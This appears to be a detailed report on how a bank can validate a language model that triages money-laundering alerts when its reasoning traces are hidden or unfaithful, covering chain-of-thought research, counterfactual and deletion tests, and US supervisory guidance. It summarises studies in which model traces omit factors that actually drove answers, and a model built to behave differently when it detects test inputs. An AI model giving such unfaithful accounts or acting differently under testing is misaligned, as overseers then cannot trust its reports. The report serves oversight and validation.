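Fazl Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation, because a coherent trace need not reflect how the model reached its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, they found that about a quarter of the papers they surveyed on chain-of-thought treated it as evidence that a model is interpretable. The proportion was higher in medicine, where mistakes are more serious.

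Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and object to the term "reasoning trace". They prefer "intermediate tokens", because training typically rewards a model for a correct final answer and does nothing to make the text before it accurate. On their view, when R1 writes "aha", the text has only become one token longer, although a reader assumes a sudden insight. They also cite experiments in which models trained on incorrect traces answered questions better than models trained on correct ones. They accept that some traces may make sense to a reader, but say this could be accidental. They advise basing trust on checks of the solution.

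Much of the evidence in *Position* comes from its authors' own laboratory, and Kambhampati also co-wrote the school mathematics study. The paper's advice is hard for a bank to follow, because software can check a route through a maze instantly, but checking whether a closed alert was innocent takes an investigation. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because these have a meaning outside the model, so the bank can rely on its log of look-ups even if they are right about traces.

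The main reply is that a trace is informative when the task is too hard to do without one. Scott Emmons and colleagues make this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If a model can answer a question immediately, its trace may be a justification written after the answer was settled. If it cannot, the trace serves as the working memory that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes, so the steps have to appear where a reader can see them. Most planted-hint experiments use questions that models can answer without a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also describes current models as typically monitorable on tasks that require a trace, but says this is not guaranteed to last.

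Duzan and Stickland tested the reply by making a biasing fact harder to work out. The model had to choose between airlines, and the original prompt stated that one airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. In the harder version, the model had to connect the airline to a parent group, the group to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine for withholding overtime pay. The AI reviewer's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%, so the reply is partly right, but the reviewer still missed about half the cases. Most of the models had to write out their reasoning once the chain had six links. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it had 15, which suggests that stronger models will have to write down less.

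Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a deeper problem. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a patient's details and asked it to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept only the cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. Then they removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right over many runs. The smallest share of right answers that the detail can have influenced is

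R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of right answers with the detail and p₀ the rate without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, R is 20%, so the detail influenced at least one right answer in five. If traces disclosed such influences reliably, at least one in five would cite the detail as a reason. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of right answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never cited either.

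A model may need its trace for one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values and then take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues checked whether this had happened by adding the patient's sex only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect, so sex had mostly influenced the earlier reasoning, without the model citing it. They suspect that a factor will reliably show in the trace only if the model has to work on it for many steps in a row, but they have not tested this.

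In the bank's case, the reply holds for some facts but not others. A model that has to follow money through 15 companies will probably write down at least part of the route. But a customer's surname, or the word "closed" beside an old alert, can influence the model without it having to work anything out, so the trace may not mention it.

### What a validator can still do with a trace

A trace that doesn't give the model's real reasons can still help a validator find errors, because the validator can check its statements against the file. The restaurant trace, for example, gives last year's deposits as 71,000. If the bank's statements show 17,000, the validator can use the tool-call log to find out whether the look-up returned the wrong figure or the model misread the right one. The validator can then correct the figure and run the case again to see whether the recommendation changes.

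A trace can also suggest what to test, as the mention of the March alert did. Checking a lead that turns out to be wrong takes the bank only a few minutes.

Traces cannot prove that a forbidden factor, such as religion, played no part in a decision. Suppose a validator reads 300 traces and none of them cites religion. By the rule of three, the validator can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the model's traces cite it. But if traces cite religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changes the decision, as in the loan experiment, it could still be changing about 8% of recommendations (1% / 0.124), or 4,000 alerts a year. If traces never cite religion even when it changes the decision, reading them puts no upper limit on how often that happens.

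To narrow that range, the bank would need to know how often its own model's traces mention religion when religion affects the recommendation. It can find out only by changing the customer's religion in many files and seeing which recommendations change. That experiment measures religion's influence directly, so the bank no longer needs the traces to determine it.

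## What can a validator do without the trace?

The experiment with customers' religion is a counterfactual test: the validator changes one fact and checks whether the recommendation changes. It requires only access to the model and a supply of files. A bank can combine it with several other methods that work from outside the model. These methods can't show why the model closed a particular alert, but together they can rule out many bad reasons and limit the harm from those that remain.

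### Counterfactual tests

Suppose the validator takes 400 alert files and changes the customer's nationality from the bank's home country to another. The recommendation changes in 28 files, or 7%. Because the model's output is partly random, some recommendations would have changed anyway, so the validator also reruns another 400 files without editing them. In that group 12 change, or 3%. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

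√(0.07 × 0.93 / 400 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 0.0153

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 1 to 7 percentage points. Across 50,000 alerts a year, nationality would appear to change the outcome of between 500 and 3,500.

However, a plain rerun controls only for randomness. An edit also changes the wording, which affects models' answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek's R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the figure was 14.1%. In a second experiment, on triage advice, they tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit had more effect than random variation between runs in 14 of these, but in 12 of the 14 it had no clear effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

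The bank therefore needs a third group of files with a harmless rewording about as long as the nationality edit, because longer paraphrases change more answers. On one triage question, Yang and colleagues found that the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% of the text to 60%. If harmless rewording changes 24 of the bank's 400 recommendations (6%), the gap shrinks to 1 point, with an interval from −2.4 to 4.4. The bank then no longer has evidence that nationality matters, but it hasn't shown that nationality is irrelevant.

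The validator should also count how many changes go in each direction. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency-department cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The models assigned a different level of urgency in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes went against men about as often as against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. If 15 of the bank's 28 changes go to "escalate" and 13 go to "close", they give no sign of bias. If 22 of them go from "close" to "escalate" when the customer becomes foreign, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests. The bank would then have a problem even if rewording changed just as many recommendations in total.

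The average effect can also be small even when the effects on a few groups are large. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, tested three conventional machine-learning models on simulated transactions. Setting the sender's country to the United States changed only 0.14% to 0.21% of predictions. But one of the models flagged more than five times as many transactions with the sender's country set to one particular country as with it set to the United States.

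Country is a harder case than religion because anti-money-laundering guidance treats country as a legitimate sign of risk. Multerer and colleagues separate its direct effect on the model from its effect through customers' behaviour, such as how often they send money. Changing the nationality field while leaving the transactions alone measures only the direct effect. The bank then has to decide how much direct effect its policy allows.

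Counterfactual tests cover only the facts that someone thinks of changing. If the model reacts to surnames or to the language of payment references, changing the nationality field won't reveal it.

### Relations that must hold

Validators can also check whether the model's answers to related files are consistent with each other. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the bank can run the test on any of its 50,000 alerts.

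For the restaurant, listing the nine deposits in a different order shouldn't change the recommendation. Adding three more deposits of $9,500 should never turn "escalate" into "close". Choosing these relations takes some thought. For example, raising every deposit by $1,000 increases the total but arguably makes the pattern less suspicious, because each deposit would then exceed the $10,000 reporting threshold.

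Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on three models, using 36 relations and four kinds of language task. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked a sample of more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the meaning too much or too little. At similar rates, a bank that ran 1,000 tests would get about 180 violations, of which about 110 would be real faults. The models are old now, so a current one would probably violate fewer relations.

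A pass is limited evidence that the model is right, because a model can satisfy the relation even when its original answer is wrong. This happened in about 27% of all the tests, or roughly a third of the passes. A model that misreads a file usually misreads a slightly edited copy in the same way, and a model that closed every alert would pass both restaurant tests.

### Repeated runs

Bank validators are used to models that always return the same output for the same input. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* describes this assumption as the basis of two decades of practice. With a language model, validators have to measure how consistent the outputs are when the same input is repeated.

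In the nationality example, a rerun changed 3% of recommendations. Every file may have a small chance of changing, or 6% of files may be coin tosses, which differ between two runs half the time, while the rest never change. Running each file ten times would distinguish these possibilities, because a coin-toss file gives the same answer all ten times only once in 512 attempts. If the changes come from coin-toss files, the bank could send those files, about 3,000 a year, to its investigators and trust the rest to be stable.

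Stable answers can still be wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the bank takes a majority vote of five runs. If each run has an independent 20% chance of error on every file, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if the model is always right on 80% of files and always wrong on the rest, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many runs the bank uses. A model that defers to an analyst's old decision makes this second, repeatable kind of error, and might close the restaurant alert in 20 runs out of 20.

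Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests until each had ten runs. Only 28% failed every time, so a single run can easily miss a fault. Failing consistently also didn't distinguish real faults from false alarms. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed all ten runs.

In live use, the bank could run the model on each alert three times and escalate if any run recommends it. A suspicious alert that the model closes one time in ten would then be closed one time in 1,000. The bank would pay three times as much for the model and investigate more innocent alerts, and the extra runs wouldn't help with alerts that the model always gets wrong.

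### Removing or altering the evidence

The rationale for the restaurant alert cites a seasonal pattern, which the model could have found only in last year's statements. The validator deletes those statements and reruns the file to test whether the rationale depended on them. If the model still recommends "close" and still mentions the seasonal pattern, it was not relying on the statements. The validator can also delete something the rationale doesn't cite, such as the March alert. If the recommendation changes to "escalate" in most of ten runs, the March alert affected the recommendation and the rationale left it out.

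In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) applied the deletion test to simulated money-laundering alerts. They scored whether a system stopped citing the deleted item and adjusted its reasons or its decision as expected. A system that retrieved documents and had to cite them scored 0.57 out of 1. A version with built-in counterfactual checks scored 0.76, which is less impressive than it sounds because the score measures much the same thing as the checks.

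Deleting a passage is an imprecise test of whether the model used it, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the file, or the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that measuring the effect of deletion was only a little better than guessing at identifying which answers had come from the model's memory, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. To establish which answers had actually come from memory, they replaced a fact in the documents, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false date, it had used the documents, and if it gave the original date, it had used its memory.

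By this measure, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those answers anyway. The usual safeguard is software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance at detecting these answers, even though the edited passages no longer contained the claim.

For the restaurant, the validator could change last year's deposits from $71,000 to $31,000, making this year's $84,600 nearly three times as much. A rationale that still called the deposits seasonal would be unrelated to the figures. The change has to be believable. Abbas and colleagues found that one model ignored the documents 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years, but 16.3% of the time when they moved dates by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in one family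 also responded that the source seemed wrong. A bank's model is less likely to have memorized the true figures, since a customer's deposits are not public, but it may well have learned how restaurants usually trade and rely on that.

A model can also choose a citation more for a document's wording than for its content. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words of a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited. In one case, the model had correctly named the actor who plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Between 2.9% and 14.8% of citations switched to the edited passage in this way, depending on the set of questions, although the original source was still available. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*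 (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the source.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why the validator should run the unedited file as a control. In one version of their test, they edited passages that the model was already citing for another sentence. The model cited these passages 100% of the time without the edit and 79% to 90% of the time with it. Without the control, the 79% to 90% rate would look alarming.

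If a bank finds that its model's rationales are unrelated to the evidence, the model may still be accurate. But the bank should stop showing those rationales to investigators as reasons, because they make the recommendation look better supported than it is.

### Feature attribution and stand-in models

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the result. One common approach, Shapley values, comes from game theory. The validator runs the model with different parts of the input removed, then averages the difference each part makes when it is added back, over every possible order of adding the parts.

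Two invented models show how the scores can mislead. Each reacts to only two items in the restaurant's file.

| Items left in the file | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Escalate | Escalate |
| Business type only | Close | Escalate |
| March alert only | Close | Escalate |
| Both | Close | Close |

In Model A, the March alert changes the result if the validator adds it first but not if it comes second. In Model B, it changes the result only if it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, the alert scores one half in both models, as does the business type, so the two models have identical scores. Yet if the bank deletes the March alert from the full file, Model A still closes the case, while Model B escalates it.

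Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For models as flexible as neural networks, several popular methods, including those based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change in a feature. A validator who wants to know how the output would change without the March alert should delete the alert and rerun the model.

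A stand-in model is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that the validator fits to the recommendations of the complicated one. It can match most of those recommendations without explaining them. If the alert model closes 94% of alerts, for example, the rule "always close" reproduces 94% of its recommendations. The validator should therefore check how many of the escalations the stand-in reproduces.

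Some methods build a separate stand-in for each case by making many altered copies of the file and fitting a formula to the model's results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone on real records but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificially altered. LIME and SHAP are widely used explanation tools that work from altered records, so their explanations pointed to the harmless feature. A provider has little reason to build such a model, but language models can often recognise a test, so when half of a file's contents are missing, they may behave in ways that the bank would never see in real use.

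Attribution scores and surrogate models still help a validator find, with little effort, factors that may influence the model's decisions. If a rule about old alerts reproduces many of those decisions, the validator has a good reason to run a counterfactual test on old alerts.

### Comparison with an open-weight model

The bank could run the same alerts through an open-weight model on its own machines and read that model's traces. If the two models disagree about an alert, an investigator should look at it. If they agree, the open-weight model's trace still may not explain the other model's answer.

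Two models can easily reach high agreement when most alerts are innocent. Suppose each model escalates 60 of 1,000 alerts and they agree on 950. They would agree on about 887 even if their choices were unrelated. Each model escalates 25 alerts that the other doesn't, so they agree on only 35 of the 60 alerts that each escalates.

Models can also behave alike for different reasons. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 both tended to rate women as less urgent than men in the emergency cases. When Young and Matthews changed the patient's stated gender but kept the first name, Gemini's bias disappeared, and it rated the woman as less urgent exactly as often as the man. DeepSeek still rated the woman as less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man. A hospital that used one of these models to explain the other would have looked for the wrong cause.

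A validator can therefore use an open model's trace to form hypotheses about the hosted model. If old alerts often appear in the trace, the validator can test whether they also sway the hosted model. Their absence from the trace, however, is not evidence about the hosted model either way.

### Splitting the task into steps

The bank can also change the system so that less of the work is hidden. Instead of asking for a recommendation on the whole file, it asks for a series of smaller outputs, each of which someone or something can check:

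1. The model lists the cash deposits. Ordinary software adds them up and compares the list with the bank's ledger: nine deposits, $84,600.
2. Software compares the total with the same weeks last year: $71,000, so a rise of 19%.
3. The model lists the evidence it would need but doesn't have. A checklist for this type of alert shows whether it should have asked for card takings.
4. The model marks which of the bank's written signs of structuring are present. An investigator can check a sample.
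5. The model makes a recommendation using only the outputs of steps 1 to 4.

The last restriction provides most of the benefit. If step 5 receives a few fixed fields instead of the whole file, the model can't react to the surname or the March alert at that step. They could still influence steps 3 and 4, where the validator can test for their effect separately. The validator can also put a false figure into step 2 and see whether the recommendation changes.

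Torres and colleagues used automatic checks of this kind. Their software rejected any output that cited a nonexistent document or gave an amount that conflicted with the file, and returned it to the model for correction. The full system had a numerical error rate of 3%, compared with 11% for a model that received only a summary of the alert and the transactions. The data were simulated, and a 3% error rate would still leave many wrong figures in 50,000 files.

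Even when the task is split, nobody can see how the model makes the judgment in step 5, and splitting has drawbacks. If each of five steps is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final result is right only about 95% of the time. More explicit reasoning doesn't always help either. When Young and Matthews told five models to reason step by step, all five agreed less with human triage decisions, and four became more sensitive to the patient's gender. They changed the instructions rather than redesigning the process, but their findings are a good reason to test the split version against the original before adopting it.

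### Limits on use and human review

The remaining method is to rely on the model less. In parallel running, investigators decide every alert as before while the model makes recommendations that they don't see. Three months would cover about 12,500 alerts, of which 250 would be suspicious. If the model missed none of those, its miss rate would be at most about 1.2%. Parallel running also tests the whole system on current alerts, which is hard to do any other way, but the bank saves no labour during the test.

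A narrow scope restricts the model to the kind of alert the bank has tested it on. Thresholds send the most serious cases, such as every alert involving more than $100,000, to people regardless of what the model recommends. Both limit the damage from mistakes but don't make them less frequent among the alerts the model is still allowed to handle.

Human review is the safeguard that banks mention most often, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a model wrongly closes ten suspicious alerts a year and investigators recheck a random 5% of closed alerts, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that they recheck none of the ten. The bank would catch more errors by focusing on doubtful alerts, such as those on which repeated runs of the model disagree.

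Reviewers also tend to follow the recommendation in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

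An investigator should therefore record a verdict before seeing the model's. That takes nearly as long as working without the model, so the bank can do it only for a sample or for the riskiest alerts. For the rest, the bank can measure how well review works by adding some old alerts known to be suspicious to the queue each month, marked "close". If investigators catch 60 out of 100, the review stops roughly 50% to 70% of such errors. It may stop a smaller share of the model's real errors, because alerts that mislead the model are probably harder for people too.

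*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

### A validation plan for the alert model

The methods miss different problems, so the order of testing matters. Tests that need few resources and might end the project should come first. Suppose the bank uses the model only for alerts about business customers' cash deposits totaling less than $100,000. That scope includes the restaurant and covers 20,000 alerts a year, about 400 of them suspicious.

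| Stage | What the validator does | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Past alerts | Runs the model on 600 past alerts that investigators have confirmed as suspicious | No misses |
| Stability | Runs 1,000 files ten times each | The bank finds out which kinds of alert are unstable and assigns them to investigators |
| Influences | Changes nationality, surname, business type and earlier alerts, each in 400 files, with plain reruns and harmless rewordings as controls | No factor has more effect than rewording, or an uneven direction, unless bank policy allows it |
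| Relations | Reorders deposits and adds new ones just under $10,000 | Someone has explained every violation |
| Evidence | Deletes or alters the documents cited in 200 rationales | If the rationales don't respond, investigators no longer see them |
| Parallel running | Compares the model with investigators on all alerts for three months, about 100 of them suspicious | No misses |
| Live use | Escalates if any of three runs does, adds known suspicious alerts to the review queue and repeats the earlier tests on each new version | The bank suspends the model if reviewers find more misses than it agreed in advance |

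A validator can use feature attribution and an open-weight model to find other possible factors for the third stage. Splitting the task is a design choice, so the bank should decide on it before testing begins.

If the influence test fails on earlier alerts, the bank can simply remove them from the file and start again. Young and Matthews found that removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the share of Gemini-3-Flash's decisions that changed between paired cases from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of agreement with human triage. Removal may work less well if other details reveal the same information.

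Suppose the model passes everything, with the nationality results from the worked example and changes split evenly between the two directions. The validator should then write down what remains uncertain, in terms that the people who approve the model can use:

- **Missed alerts.** The model missed none of 700 suspicious alerts, including those from parallel running. With 95% confidence, it misses at most 0.43% of alerts like these, or fewer than two a year.
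- **Errors in past decisions.** That figure counts only suspicious alerts that investigators recognised. If they overlook 5% of suspicious alerts, the model may overlook the same ones, about 20 a year, and none of the tests would reveal it.
- **Nationality.** Changing it altered no more than about 4.4 percentage points more recommendations than harmless rewording did. An effect of that size would still change up to 880 recommendations a year.
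- **Other influences.** The bank tested four factors. It has no evidence about any others, or about combinations of factors.
- **Reasons.** Nobody knows why the model closes any particular alert, and its stated rationale does not settle the question.
- **Validity.** The results apply to one version of the model, one set of instructions and the methods of laundering that appear in the bank's past alerts.

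## What do supervisors and the law require?

The validator of the alert model has to tell the bank's managers that nobody knows why the model closes any particular alert. The managers will ask whether the bank is allowed to use such a model, and they may fear that it isn't, because a bank could hardly follow rules on model risk or fair lending while its provider hides the model's reasoning.

None of the main regulatory texts for banks in the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union requires anyone to read a model's reasoning trace as a condition of using it. Most concern evidence that the model works and that somebody is in control of it. Others entitle the person affected by a decision to an explanation. These are harder to satisfy, because the explanation must give the real reasons and a model's own account of them may be wrong.

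### The 2011 guidance and models that banks could not open

Bank supervisors dealt with closed models long before language models existed. By 2011, banks were buying credit scores and fraud detectors from vendors that kept their code secret. US guidance issued that year, in Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, includes a passage on such products.

Under that passage, a bank applied the same principles to a model it bought as to its own models, with some changes in method. It had to obtain evidence from the vendor about the model's design, intended use and test results, and then validate its own use of the model. If the vendor withheld the code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

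The tests in the previous section follow much the same approach as the 2011 guidance. A counterfactual test is a form of sensitivity analysis, and parallel running benchmarks the model against investigators. The guidance treated hidden workings as a reason to test differently rather than to reject the model. A bank would have had more trouble obtaining evidence about the model's design, because the developers of leading language models disclose little about their training data and a reasoning trace would not have supplied that information.

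Banks took the guidance seriously, although it was formally only advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC issued with Bulletin 2026-13. The new version does not cover generative AI, which includes all language models, or agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions such as looking up records or sending payments. The agencies say they excluded both because they are new and changing quickly.

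The alert model might have fallen outside the new guidance even without this exclusion. The Federal Reserve and the OCC define a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", but the alert model produces the word "close" or "escalate". The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

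The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced the new text, also replaced a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems, and the OCC rescinded its own copy of that statement. The 2021 statement was closer to the running example, so a bank that uses a language model to review alerts has less guidance than it had a year earlier.

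Banks are still supervised when they use tools outside the scope of the new guidance. One footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for those tools, using its own risk management practices. Another reserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The American Banker article predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI, and who provides effective challenge.

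A missing trace alone is unlikely to lead to such action, at least from the OCC. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces a statement by Jonathan Gould, the head of the agency, announcing a joint rule with the FDIC on unsafe or unsound practices. Gould called on examiners and banks to put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about process and documentation. An incomplete record of a model's reasoning looks like a documentation concern. Failing to report laundering could be a violation of law, so the model's miss rate matters more to the bank's legal position than a missing trace.

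A bank that chooses to validate its language models anyway can draw on the new guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or method, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice is to learn as much as possible about the product's design, development data and performance, then monitor its results. An outside party may do the validation. In urgent cases, a bank may start using a model before validation is complete if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely.

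The guidance also treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, which would put the alert model among the riskiest. When a model's design depends heavily on expert judgment, the guidance recommends outcomes analysis to assess that judgment. A bank is in a similar position with a language model, because it can assess the model's judgment mainly by its results.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In mid-May they were still planning to issue it, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). By June, supervisors had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

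### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a fuller account of what its examiners may look at. Despite its title, the framework covers the ordinary language models that banks already use, because a September executive order uses "super intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out.

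The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of super intelligence is a resource for examiners and creates no duties for banks, so it cannot oblige a bank to obtain reasoning traces. Banks don't have to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), but they can use it to prepare for an examination.

Its main principle is that controls should increase with the harm a failure could cause, however simple or sophisticated the technology. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. When the alert model closes an alert, the bank stops scrutinizing it. An examiner could reasonably treat that as a serious transfer of authority to the model, even though the model moves no money.

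Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components in more detail. Several bear on a model whose reasoning the bank cannot see:

- **Purpose.** Before launch and after any material change, a bank may write down what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it may use, what it may do and when a person has to step in. For the alert model, this could include the limit of $100,000 in cash deposits from the previous section.
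- **Risk rating.** Explainability is one factor among many, alongside the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, and the system's autonomy. A hidden trace might therefore raise the alert model's rating, and with it the amount of testing, but it doesn't rule the model out.
- **Model risk.** Some of the traditional principles may still help. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to a system that gives varying answers or that a third party keeps updating.
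- **Monitoring.** A bank may track average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. Wrongly closed alerts are such events.
- **Human oversight.** A person "in the loop" approves each output before anyone acts on it. A person "on the loop" watches the system and needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene.
- **Compliance.** The bank's legal duties stay the same, though an opaque system may make it harder to explain an outcome or to notice a breach.

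The framework groups testing with auditability, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", which means evidence that the bank's controls keep working. This suits a bank without traces, because the bank can show that a control works without knowing how the model reasons. For example, it can plant alerts known to be suspicious in the review queue and measure how many of the model's mistakes the investigators catch.

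State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations.

### The law on suspicious transactions

Anti-money-laundering law applies to the restaurant alert whichever tool the bank uses. A US bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or that the customer has split up payments to avoid a report. The restaurant's deposits of $84,600 are well above this threshold.

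"Has reason to suspect" is an objective test. If the facts in the file gave the bank reason to suspect structuring, it had to report the deposits, even if the model produced a plausible argument for closing the alert. A bank that correctly closed the alert did not break any reporting rule by lacking the trace.

The law requires little paperwork for a closed alert. In October 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, and the bank supervisors issued answers to common questions. They said that banks have no duty to document a decision not to file a report, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. The stated rationale for the restaurant alert would probably be enough, although the previous sections give good reasons not to believe it. A bank must keep a copy of each report it does file, with the supporting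 documents, for five years.

The customer gets no explanation either, because a bank is not allowed to tell customers when it files a report about them. The restaurant's owner therefore could not demand to see the model's reasoning.

Keeping the trace could even weaken the bank's position. The invented trace for the restaurant contains the words "Looks like structuring" and ends with "Close". If the restaurant turned out to be laundering money, a prosecutor could use those words to argue that the bank's own system had detected the problem. This gives banks an incentive to throw traces away, but it is a bad reason, because the same words would have helped a validator find the fault before it did much harm.

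### Can anyone validate a generative model?

According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion article from the trade publication Risk.net, most US banks classed Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar products as productivity tools rather than models. That let them introduce the tools quickly, without the validation that the 2011 guidance expected. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, still validated generative models by default.

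The head of AI at one large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind Copilot, that people can adapt to many tasks. By contrast, Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, has argued that banks should classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and formally validate them before use.

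Sharma and the AI head disagree less than they seem to. Sharma accepts that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, and wants validation mainly to reveal their weaknesses so that the bank can manage them. Validation also concerns a stated use, and a general assistant has no single use, so the AI head is right that validating one for every task is impractical. If employees used Copilot for 200 different tasks, and the bank wanted to show that it makes serious mistakes in at most 1% of cases on each, the bank would have to check 299 answers per task, or 59,800 in all, and find no serious mistakes. It would have to repeat this after each major update.

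The alert model is different because the bank gives it one task, one format and one set of instructions, so the bank can validate that use even though it cannot validate the underlying model. The label "productivity tool" also becomes misleading when people use a product differently. Copilot is a drafting aid when an employee asks it to tidy up an email, but an investigator who pastes in a customer's file and asks whether to close the alert is using it as an untested alert model.

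Sharma recommends two further controls. The first is a library of approved prompts, which would turn some open-ended uses into defined ones that the bank can test. The second is keeping a person in the loop, which Sharma calls "the single most important control" for mitigating risks such as hallucination, where a model makes things up. The experiment with radiologists gives reason to doubt that ranking, since even experienced reviewers often followed wrong suggestions. Sharma's recommendation to classify these systems as models draws on tests at a bank, but outsiders cannot assess the results because they are confidential.

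Google's *Applying Existing AI/ML Model Risk Management Guidance* takes a position between the two. It argues that supervisors should rely mainly on extensive, continuing tests of outcomes, and that explaining single outputs may not establish whether a model as a whole is sound. The argument resembles London's case for trusting results in medicine, and the evidence on unfaithful traces supports it. But Google sells models and withholds their raw reasoning, so it would benefit from this policy. Outcome tests are also much better at catching frequent mistakes than rare ones.

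Banks that have stopped validating may have to start again. According to the Risk.net article, supervisors let banks develop their own practices before 2011 and then turned those practices into guidance. Supervisors could do so again if enough large banks validate their generative models voluntarily.

### Britain and Canada

In Britain the main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and covers banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that recommends closing an alert could count.

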